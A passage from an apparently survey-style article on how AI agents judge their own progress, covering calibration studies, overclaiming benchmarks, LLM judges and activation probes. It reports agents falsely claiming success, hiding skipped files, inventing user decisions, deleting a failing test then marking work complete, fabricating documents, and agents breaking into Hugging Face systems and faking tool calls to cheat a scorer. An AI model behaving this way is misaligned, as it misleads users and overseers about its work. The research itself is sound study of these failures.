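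The percentages are approximate because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models tested, did the sorting. The third group also depends partly on how progress is defined. Someone looking for bread learns something by opening an empty cabinet, even though this changes none of the task's conditions. But eating an eggplant doesn't count as eating bread under any reasonable definition, and a hidden disturbance can't explain that error either.

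The models also missed steps that undid earlier work. In another run, a disturbance made the agent drop a piece of bread. The agent took its empty hand, usually a sign of success, to mean that it had eaten the bread, and it reported progress with 88% confidence. Yet the bread was visible on the floor, and the text record showed that the agent's hunger had not changed.

A model can fail to report a setback without claiming progress. DeepSeek's model correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop. A disturbance then made it drop the mop, and it reported no change because the stain was still there and it wasn't sitting down. It was 99% confident both times. Its reasoning would have been sound if it had been asked about its current progress, but it was asked about the effect of the step.

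*SCOPER*, another benchmark (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence of how often agents repair such losses. It tested ten models on 870 household tasks, with the same rule-based program carrying out every agent's actions. In 60 tasks, the program undid or disrupted something partway through, for example by making a washed bowl dirty again. GPT-6 Astra still completed 66% of these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 57%. An agent can't complete such a task without repairing the damage, so these models must have responded to at least that share of the disruptions. The six weakest models completed at most 6%, but they also failed most comparable tasks when nothing went wrong, so their results are weak evidence of what they noticed.

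### From a false step report to a false forecast

Yang and colleagues then examined whether a mistake about one step affects the forecast for the whole task. They compared each forecast with the next one in the same run. The agents changed their list of expected achievements in only 12.5% of these pairs. These changes were usually improvements, and accuracy rose by 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. In 90.9% of the other pairs, or about 80% of all pairs, the agent predicted complete success both times.

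When agents revised their forecasts after a false report of progress, the share of requirements they expected to meet rose by 30.6 points on average, and the accuracy of their forecasts fell by 27.3 points. When agents kept the same forecast, their confidence in it rose after both true and false reports, but rose less after false ones.

Yang and colleagues conclude that errors in judging a step spread to the forecast. But the agents gave both judgments in the same round, so a single misreading could have caused both errors. An agent that wrongly thinks it has eaten the bread will report progress and expect to finish the task, even if neither report influences the other. Researchers could test this by telling the agent, after a false report of progress, that its last step changed nothing, then checking whether its forecast falls.

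In each round, the agent sees all its earlier judgments, so a false claim about the bread is still visible in later rounds. The late overestimates therefore fit the cue-based view's prediction about false notes, but the experiment doesn't test that prediction, since no agent worked without its earlier reports.

### Confidence that ranks judgments but is too high

The agents' stated confidence was generally higher than their accuracy. Gemini's average confidence in its estimates of current progress stayed between 96.2% and 96.9%. The other seven models became less confident in later rounds, but their accuracy fell more.

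Even so, confidence helped distinguish correct judgments from wrong ones. The table gives two AUROCs for each kind of judgment made during the run. The pooled figure combines reports from all runs, while the within-run figure compares only reports from the same run, so differences between tasks can't inflate it.

| | Current progress: pooled | Within runs | Effect of last step: pooled | Within runs | Final outcome: pooled | Within runs |
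|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
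| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

All the pooled figures are above 0.5, as are all the within-run figures except Gemini's for the effect of the last step. Confidence was least informative about single steps, which is also where the false reports of progress occurred.

The high figures for current progress call for some caution because both accuracy and confidence fell as the runs went on. An agent could score well above 0.5 within a run merely by becoming less sure over time. Falling confidence would still help a user decide when to check, but it wouldn't show that the agent can tell which of two late reports is wrong. Comparing reports from the same stage of different attempts at one task would test whether it can.

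Confidence in the forecasts made before the run had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study. The two sets of figures are roughly comparable because these models nearly always predicted success, so a correct forecast mostly meant a completed task. But the household tasks varied far more in difficulty, and a model needs little self-knowledge to be more confident about waving a hand than about a task with several parts.

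To correct the overconfidence, Yang and colleagues adjusted each stated probability q with a formula that has two settings, a and b:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = a × ln(q / (1 − q)) + b

Here r is the adjusted probability. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, a stated 95% becomes 73% and a stated 70% becomes 48%. They chose the settings on some tasks and tested them on others. ECE fell for every model and every kind of judgment. For forecasts made during the run, its range fell from 0.09–0.45 to 0.04–0.08.

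Like the correction in the coding study, this adjustment doesn't improve discrimination. The ECE of Gemini's single-step judgments was only 0.0003 after the adjustment, because all the adjusted probabilities fell into one bin and their mean almost equaled the model's accuracy. The adjusted probabilities were still nearly useless for deciding which report to check.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

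The agents in SCOPER had less information than those in EmbodiedMonitor. After each action they received images and a message that the action had finished, even when it had failed. They also had to discover part of the task by looking, such as which dishes were dirty. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, completed 42% of the tasks, while people using the same interface completed 95%.

In 30% to 55% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the agent stopped before it had met every requirement. In the rest, it reached its action limit. During the runs, Wei and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about objects, the effects of actions and the progress of the task. The models answered 39% to 68% correctly, and people about 97%. These scores combine all the question types, so they don't show how well the models judged progress.

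In a separate experiment, the researchers told the agents after each action whether it had achieved its purpose, and the success rate rose by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points. Telling them the true state of every visible object instead raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. Agents therefore fail some tasks because they misjudge whether their last action worked. But even with feedback on each action, GPT-6 Astra completed only about half of the tasks, so most of its failures had other causes.

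*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether agents reached a goal and whether they reported reaching it. The agents worked from one image at a time and had to end each run with a report such as "success", "fail" or, when the task was to inspect something, "open" or "closed". The table shows four of the 20 models, which are older than those in EmbodiedMonitor. Each made 1,000 runs.

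| | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | Reached but never reported | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but InternVL failed to report it about half the time. In those runs, it mostly kept moving around the home until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom failed to report a success, but mainly because it reported success in most runs, whether or not it had succeeded.

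Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The late overestimates in EmbodiedMonitor are different because those agents had often completed part of the task. Chen and colleagues note that a model may report success because it misjudges the state of the task or simply to end the run, and their data can't distinguish the two.

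A missing or wrong report can also result from the answer's format, as it did with the stage labels. RoboBrain2.5-4B got none of the inspection tasks right because it always wrote "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "closed". Other models misread what they saw. Doubao, for example, reported that the door of a closed microwave was open. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) gave 14 models a demonstration of a robot task and one image from partway through another attempt. The models could not reliably estimate how far the attempt had got, which also suggests difficulty in reading images.

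More checking is the obvious remedy, and *LEAF* (2026) instructs robot agents to check every completed subgoal, including the latest, each time they finish one. A task with five subgoals then needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 checks instead of five, so the burden that Yang and colleagues describe can grow quickly.

Wei and colleagues found that such caution can make agents run out of actions before they finish. They gave a Qwen model a memory for unmet requirements and a step that compared images from before and after each action. The share of runs that ended too early fell from 39% to 20%, but the share that ran out of actions rose from 42% to 56%, and success rose only from 19% to 24%. When they added a program that limited repeated searches and retries, success reached 37%.

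## Agents' claims of success compared with what they did

Outside experiments, users read an agent's closing message, such as "your refund has been processed", and decide whether to check. They seldom ask for a stage label or a list of the requirements the agent has met. Several teams have compared such claims of success with records of what the agents did. The rates of false or misleading claims they found range from 0.1% to more than 80%, mainly because the rates are percentages of different things.

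### Failed runs, incomplete reviews and whole sessions

Advani searched 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight families of models for "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed an action although the task failed. The rates mentioned earlier, 45–48% for airline and retail tasks and 3% for telecom, are shares of the failed runs. Most runs succeeded, so false success made up about 10% of all airline and retail runs and 0.4% of all telecom runs.

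To judge how far to trust a message that a refund has gone through, a customer needs to know what share of success claims are false. Neither percentage can be used for this, because the customer doesn't know whether the run failed. The share of false claims was 11–12% in airline and retail if every successful run also ended with a success claim, and higher if some did not.

Advani identified false successes with a program that searched for phrases such as "successfully" and for admissions of failure. Human readers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels. The program checked only the closing message, so it could also count as a false success a run in which the agent truthfully reported cancelling a flight but failed the task for another reason.

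A second set of runs avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani found that they wrote "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure excludes runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, so it covers only agents that sometimes reported failure. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

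*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do all the work they report. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job involves at least 100 files, and the agent is asked to explain what its review covered. Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

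A program counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. Reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, or 54.6% of all runs.

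The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that do part of the main agent's work. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 without subagents to 195 out of 600 with them. Misleading reports rose from 81% to 94% of incomplete reviews, but fell from 46% to 31% of all reviews because agents with subagents finished more often.

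Figures from real users' sessions are much lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study by Transluce, a research organization that examines the behavior of AI systems, of about 8,600 coding sessions. Transluce used a language model to check each session for "overselling", or describing the work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports. The model classified a case as severe if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant.

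Agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. The study's headline figure of "around 2%" applies only to SWE-chat, and the rate across both sets is about 1%. These are percentages of all sessions, including those where everything went well, and they exclude milder false claims.

| Study | What it counted | Percentage of | Rate | Share of all runs |
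|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | Claim of a completed action | Failed runs | 45–48% | about 10% |
| Advani, telecom | Claim of a completed action | Failed runs | 3% | 0.4% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Status "success" | Failed runs with a status | 75.8% | not reported |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review, or silence about the gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% | 54.6% |
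| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | All sessions | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Zhang, Transluce's sessions | Severe overselling | All sessions | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The figures in the last column still vary widely because the studies also differ in what they count and how hard the work was. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files partly because agents did not reliably make false claims when working with smaller ones, and they warn against applying the rates they found to agents' work in general.

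### What the false claims hid

Each OverclaimBench job contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup program that fails but reports success. The table shows how often agents missed these defects, with results pooled across all models and jobs.

| Agent's review and report | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
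| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. These percentages count each defect in each run separately, so they are not the share of runs that missed a defect.

Whether agents reported a defect depended largely on whether they had read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when all of those lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% when some or all had not. The false claim itself did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more, though that group included many proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. The false claim harms users afterwards, because it gives them no reason to look again.

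A false report takes up users' time even when they discover it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026), by a different Zhang, examined SWE-chat conversations in which agents later admitted that a report was wrong. Overstated success was the most common problem. Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded response and running time.

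### Why another model may not catch them

Developers often have a second language model read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five different prompts on τ²-bench. The best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones, and giving it the full task specification did not help (0.63).

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Among failed runs, they were more likely to accept the work as complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

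Advani also reports that no judge exceeded 0.54 on AppWorld, but this result is little evidence of whether judges can detect failure. The test compared 100 runs that ended in a false claim of success with 100 that ended in an honest report of failure. All 200 had failed, so a perfect judge would have confidently called every one a failure and scored 0.5.

A simple program that learned which words and phrases go with false success did much better than the judges on τ²-bench. When each method could send 10% of runs to a human reviewer, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. About half of the program's warnings were false alarms. The comparison was uneven because the program had learned from runs with known outcomes and the judges had not. When the program was moved between airline and retail tasks, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.67. The judges included GPT-4o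 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

A better judge still can't tell whether an agent succeeded if the record doesn't contain that information. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent repeatedly revised its work, and simulated users determined how well each version did. The agent had no access to the simulation. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 30 of them (56%) the measured result stayed the same or got worse. Because the claim never varied, it couldn't be used to identify which changes had helped, much like agent A's constant forecast in the first section.

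Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

- The agent decided for itself. It accepted everything, and its results ended up 19% below the best level it had reached.
- A strong language model read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.
- A separate evaluator measured the results with the simulated users. This loop achieved better results than the one in which the agent decided for itself.

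The same language model then judged a task whose success could be checked from the work itself, and it no longer accepted any false progress. This suggests that the judge had failed on the first task because it lacked information. In another variation, the outside evaluator told the agent only whether it had accepted each change, not the measured numbers. The results were nearly as good (110 compared with 113), so most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad changes.

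Park and Choi describe the experiment as a pilot. It used one agent, and each cycle built on earlier ones, so the 54 claims are not independent. The 56% could be very different with another agent or task.

The contrast between Park and Choi's two tasks nevertheless helps to explain the other studies. In OverclaimBench, a program can check the record to see which files an agent opened. On τ²-bench, a judge can see the agent's database changes but must also work out whether they were correct. In Park and Choi's first task, neither the agent nor the judge could see how the users had responded.

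### Three explanations of one false claim

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass when one of them failed. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Mistaken belief: the agent misread the test output and took the failure for a pass.
- Habit of phrasing: the agent ends its reports this way whatever happened, so the test result has no influence on the wording.
- Knowing misstatement: the agent's reasoning notes the failed test, and it reports a pass anyway.

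"Belief" here means only the information that an agent's reasoning and actions rely on.

The rates above don't separate these explanations. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming without reference to intent, so that they could measure it by comparing the report with the record. The same is true of a definition with a more accusing name. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrow the idea of "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers. In their definition, it occurs when:

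Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is its trajectory. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds whenever the report indicates success and the trajectory shows failure. An agent that honestly misread its test output would meet this definition too.

### Evidence of mistaken belief

The clearest sign that an agent believes its own false report is that its private reasoning contains the same error. Advani found this in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success on τ²-bench, claiming success in 79% of its failed runs. In its reasoning, the agent explained why the requested action should have worked but didn't check whether it had, then told the customer it was done. Reasoning can thus strengthen a false claim when the agent uses it in place of a check.

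Another example comes from the proof reviews, in which Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty step and asked for the usual approval. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. The model seems to have recognized a familiar argument and described what it expected to find, much as people in the false-insight experiment saw "gardener" in the letters of "endanger". Smyth and colleagues present this as an interpretation, since an agent may also fail to report a defect because it loses track of what it found.

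In one of Transluce's cases, an agent had to ask a user 16 questions about a planned piece of software. The tool was broken and returned an empty answer each time, but each time the agent named in its reasoning a specific option that the user had supposedly chosen. It then saved these choices as the user's decisions. When the user complained, the agent wrote that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions".

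That admission is weak evidence that the agent knew earlier. By then it had the complaint to explain and could reread the empty answers as an outsider would. The same doubt applies to any study that starts from agents' later admissions, as the second Zhang's does. In its reasoning at the time, the agent treated the choices as real. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* still classifies the case as severe, because its scoring rules make an exception for an agent that misreads real evidence but not for one that invents an answer from nothing. A case can therefore be rated severe even if the agent didn't know it was inventing the answer.

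The household agent that counted eating an eggplant as eating bread seems to have been mistaken in the same way.

### Evidence of habit

In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If false claims came only from agents losing track of what they had read, they should be rarer when more files are unread, since two missing files are easier to overlook than 90. The result therefore suggests that the claim often doesn't depend on how much the agent has done. Subagents complicate this argument, because a main agent that has assigned every file to subagents may wrongly assume that they read them all.

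The two agent designs that Advani excluded wrote "success" whenever they finished, as a fixed part of their procedure, so this status did not reflect a judgment about the task.

The answer format also affects whether agents report problems. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, on 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as requested, for example because the tool for reading a file was broken. When the agents couldn't open the file, they gave an answer without reporting the problem in 62.5% of runs on average. The table shows how three changes affected the rate of unreported problems.

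| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No required answer format (three models) | 87.5–95% | 47.5–72.5% |
| Explicit instruction to be honest (same models) | 64–83% | 25–50% |
| A special tool for reporting failure (unreadable files) | 92.5% | 25% |

Removing the format requirement gave the agents no new information about the file, so if they had wrongly believed they had read it, they should have reported the problem no more often than before. Many of the unreported failures therefore had more to do with the answer format than with a false belief, since a reply that must be "A", "B", "C" or "D" has no obvious place for a warning. The other two changes are harder to interpret, because an instruction or a new tool can also prompt an agent to check its work.

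Some false claims may be little more than loose wording. In another Transluce case, an agent fixed a missing link in a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working", along with several things it had tested. The agent had written the link into the code and seen the new version go live, so it had good reason to expect the link to work, but it could not log in to see the page. Under the scoring rules, this is a borderline case of overselling.

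Training could produce such habits without any intention to mislead. Smyth and colleagues note that on easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it nearly always go together. A model trained on such tasks may learn to report that the work is done rather than to do it, and this shows only when the work becomes long or tedious. Or the grader may reward a convincing report because it can't detect that the work is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

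OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The benchmark has no comparable figure for o3, so this doesn't show whether the training helped.

Habit can't explain everything either, because agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of incomplete reviews, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 41%. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed falsely that it had done a full review, but it didn't mention the gap in 66% of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 made an explicit false claim whenever it misled.

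### Evidence of knowing misstatement

In some runs, an agent claims success after acknowledging in its reasoning that it fell short. In one Transluce case, an agent updating a set of software tests failed to convert one of them and deleted it. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed the failing test but that "most of the core functionality remains intact". In its summary for the user, it then marked the conversion of the tests as complete, with a check mark.

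This agent was not mistaken about the deleted test, but it may not have meant to mislead the user. It may have been summarizing its achievements and left out what it considered a minor problem, as an employee might in a report. The user is misled either way, but the omission is deception in the ordinary sense only if the agent planned to hide the deletion.

Guo and colleagues argue that agents often recognize that something is blocking the task before they substitute or invent something. In their main example, an agent notes that it can't find a document online, decides to write the document itself, and then reports that it has completed the task. An agent that does this almost certainly knows that it didn't download the document. When the requested document did not exist, agents created a false copy and presented it as genuine in 45% of runs on average.

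But the agent could have thought the substitute was an acceptable way to complete the task, since the instructions described what the document should contain. Guo and colleagues allow for this by counting an agent as honest if it gives any hint that the content is made up. The problem is therefore that the agent didn't disclose that the content was made up, whether or not it thought the substitute was acceptable.

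Whether a model reports a failure can depend on the kind of failure. When a document did not exist, GPT-5 always said so, but when the document existed and the download tool was missing, it left the failure out of its report in 72.5% of runs. A general disposition to hide failures would not explain this difference.

The strongest evidence of intent comes from agents that altered the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. To fake a tool call for a reader, an agent must distinguish to some degree between what happened and what the reader will see. These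 agents were already trying to cheat, so the figure doesn't show how often agents fake tool calls in ordinary work.

A model's reasoning text may also omit a problem even when its internal states carry a signal of error. Counting only the runs with a written acknowledgment of the problem would then underestimate how often agents knowingly misreport.

### Why only a mistaken belief is a metacognitive error

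An agent that misreads a failed test as a pass has a wrong model of its own work, which is a failure of what Nelson and Narens call monitoring. An agent that notes the failure but reports a pass has monitored its work correctly and introduces the error when it writes the report. An agent that reports success out of habit would write the same report whether its monitoring was good or bad.

The same distinction applies to people. The college students who felt sure of items they later failed to recall had misjudged what they knew. A student who lies to a teacher about having read a chapter knows they haven't read it, so the lie isn't a sign of poor metacognition.

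The distinction is harder to make when an agent claims to have checked something it only inferred, because the closing message is the same whether or not the agent knew the difference. The agent with the menu link may have confused expecting the link to appear with seeing it, which would be a monitoring error. Or it may have known that it hadn't seen the link and still listed it as checked.

The right fix for false claims of success depends on why the agent makes them. Perfect self-monitoring would prevent only the claims that come from mistaken beliefs. For habitual claims, a developer could change the report format so that the agent has to list what it did not do. For claims the agent knows are false, the developer would have to change what training rewards or check the work independently.

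This also affects how to read the measures from the first section. If a researcher computes calibration by treating each closing claim as a forecast of 100%, this agent will appear to have misjudged its work in all 60 runs, although it misjudged only 20 and detected the failure in at least 20 others.

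## Internal signals and training that could improve self-estimates

A model may carry information about its progress that never reaches its reports. As it works, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. Researchers look for information in these numbers with a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations with known labels. A common kind computes:

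P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations and P is the estimated probability that a label such as "this record contains an error" is true. Training sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

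In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one. In an invented example, a problem asks how many pens are in 4 boxes of 6, then what they cost at $2 each. If the first answer is changed from 24 to 10, a model that uses it will answer $20 instead of $48.

The researchers tested four small open-weight models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In every case, a probe distinguished records with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. It still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from its training, so it had learned more than the features of particular kinds of error. The best measure based on the models' output probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.69.

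The models' wording gave almost no sign that an answer might be wrong. Without extended reasoning, they never hedged. When asked to rate their confidence, they gave ratings at the extremes of the scale. Goel and colleagues report that answers with the highest and lowest ratings were wrong about equally often, but don't give the error rates.

The probe detected planted errors in the models' activations that the models failed to mention, which the paper calls "knowing but not saying". But the same probe was at chance (0.47 to 0.53) when it had to predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. The confidence rating was about that answer, so detecting the error doesn't show that the models had a better forecast of success than the one they stated. The chance result is also uncertain, because the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems without extended reasoning, and a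 planted error can spoil only an answer that would otherwise have been right.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* provides stronger evidence of unreported information. Hathidara studied a small Qwen agent on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation. Before any training, the agent's stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.52, or 0.61 on the steps where it gave a readable number. Its token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, did better at 0.74. Most of that advantage remained after Hathidara controlled for step number and output length. However, the figures pool different tasks, so entropy may mostly have reflected which tasks were easy.

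### Position in the reasoning and distance from the answer

Other probes estimate how far a model has got through its thinking. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) used two models that write out their thinking before they answer. If the thinking has N tokens, token j gets the label j/N, so token 300 of 1,200 is labelled 0.25. The probe estimates this position as p = θ · h, a weighted sum of the model's activations h with weights θ.

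On mathematics problems that were not in its training data, the probe's estimates followed the true position closely. They often dropped when the model began to check its work by another method, so they depended on more than the token count. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for a probe that sorts positions into ten bins, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that models also encode how much output remains.

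These probes measure distance from the end of the text, which can be very different from distance from a solution. In *DyCon* (2026), a language model judged where the correct answer first appeared in the reasoning of several models. The median point was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for a small Qwen3 model. A perfect position probe would therefore typically show about 33% progress when QwQ had already found the answer. The position also rises to 100% when the reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

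### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes.

Eisenstadt and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of θ to the activations, which raises the estimated progress:

θ · (h + αθ) = p + α|θ|²

The models then finished sooner, and the main benefit was that they could answer before reaching the token limit. On one problem about seating people at a round table, the larger model normally kept rechecking its work past a limit of 2,048 tokens, but with the change it gave the right answer after 806. On a set of mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens, its correct answers rose from 36 to 100. With a limit of 2,048, they rose only from 278 to 284, while simply telling the model to be concise produced 316.

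Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the model actively uses the signal to control its reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that their intervention made concluding words more likely. They changed only the last layer, just before the model produces its next token. Adding the same vector there favors the same words at every step, whatever the problem. If those words usually come near the end of a solution, as "final answer" does, the model will stop sooner even if it doesn't use an estimate of its progress.

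*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) also shortened and lengthened reasoning by shifting activations along a direction linked to stopping. Small shifts changed accuracy by about one percentage point, while large ones sent the model into repetitive loops. Shifting activations along such directions can change when a model stops, but neither experiment shows that the model estimates how close it is to a correct answer.

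In the arithmetic study, accuracy did not improve either when software had the models redo the step that the probe found suspicious. The probe then flagged 32–39% of the records, down from 96–100%, so the planted error was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers.

### Looking for early signs of failure in coding agents

Coding agents' activations contain some information about later work. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used probes to decode properties of an agent's current program and of versions it had not yet written, in runs with a median of 52 steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether activations from the same collection of runs could predict success.

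They compared attempts at the same task to rule out differences in difficulty, which can inflate an AUROC pooled across tasks. In their example, an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one task and one of ten at another. A predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second 10%. Of the 100 pairs of one success and one failure, it ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties within a task. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at either task.

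In the probe experiment, two open models each attempted 500 tasks ten times. The probes read activations from at most the first ten turns, and their average AUROC within tasks was only 0.51. They could identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working in, but not which attempt at a task would succeed. For one of the models, the data make a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely.

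Predictions of an attempt's outcome improve as the work goes on, as Li and colleagues also found on web research tasks. In a set of runs by older Llama models, simple features of the record predicted the outcome with a within-task AUROC of 0.51 after one turn and 0.60 after ten. The outcome may depend on choices the agent hasn't made yet, which no early signal can reveal.

### When outside software acts on a model's judgments

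Even an accurate judgment helps only if something acts on it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their feeling of knowing before each problem and their confidence after it. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models' reasoning time didn't consistently rise or fall with their confidence. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models monitor themselves but don't use the result for control.

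Barkan and colleagues found roughly the opposite problem in their contract experiment, where the models' decisions followed their estimates but the estimates were too high. The tests differed, though: those models had to accept or decline each contract, whereas nobody told Cao and colleagues' models to adjust their effort. Reasoning length is also an ambiguous sign of control, because low confidence can be a reason to work harder or to give up. People searching their memory keep going longer when their feeling of knowing is strong.

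To put the judgments to use, Cao and colleagues wrote software that controls the attempts:

1. The model rates its chance of solving the problem, solves it, and rates its answer.
2. A classifier, fitted to 100 other problems with known answers, uses both ratings to decide whether to stop or try again.
3. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.
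4. If there are several attempts, a separate call chooses one without seeing the ratings.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. The model made 2.4 attempts per problem on average, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. Always making four attempts and having a model combine them reached 53.7% and cost $1.42 per problem, compared with $0.78 for this method.

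The remaining advantage of about three points may come from the ratings or from what the model sees when it tries again. The closest test of the ratings replaced the classifier's decisions with random ones and kept the average number of attempts the same. Accuracy was 47.0% with the classifier and 45.7% with random decisions, but the test used only 100 problems, far too few to detect such a small difference.

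The ratings also varied much more across problems (standard deviation 0.27) than across attempts at the same problem (typically 0.05), which is why the final selection does not use them. The approach may not suit every model, since Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine whose ratings met all the researchers' standards for discrimination and calibration.

### Training confidence against the eventual outcome

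Instead of adding software around the model, developers can train the model's reports. Hathidara had the Qwen agent state its chance of eventual success at every step, then rewarded each statement according to how the attempt ended:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

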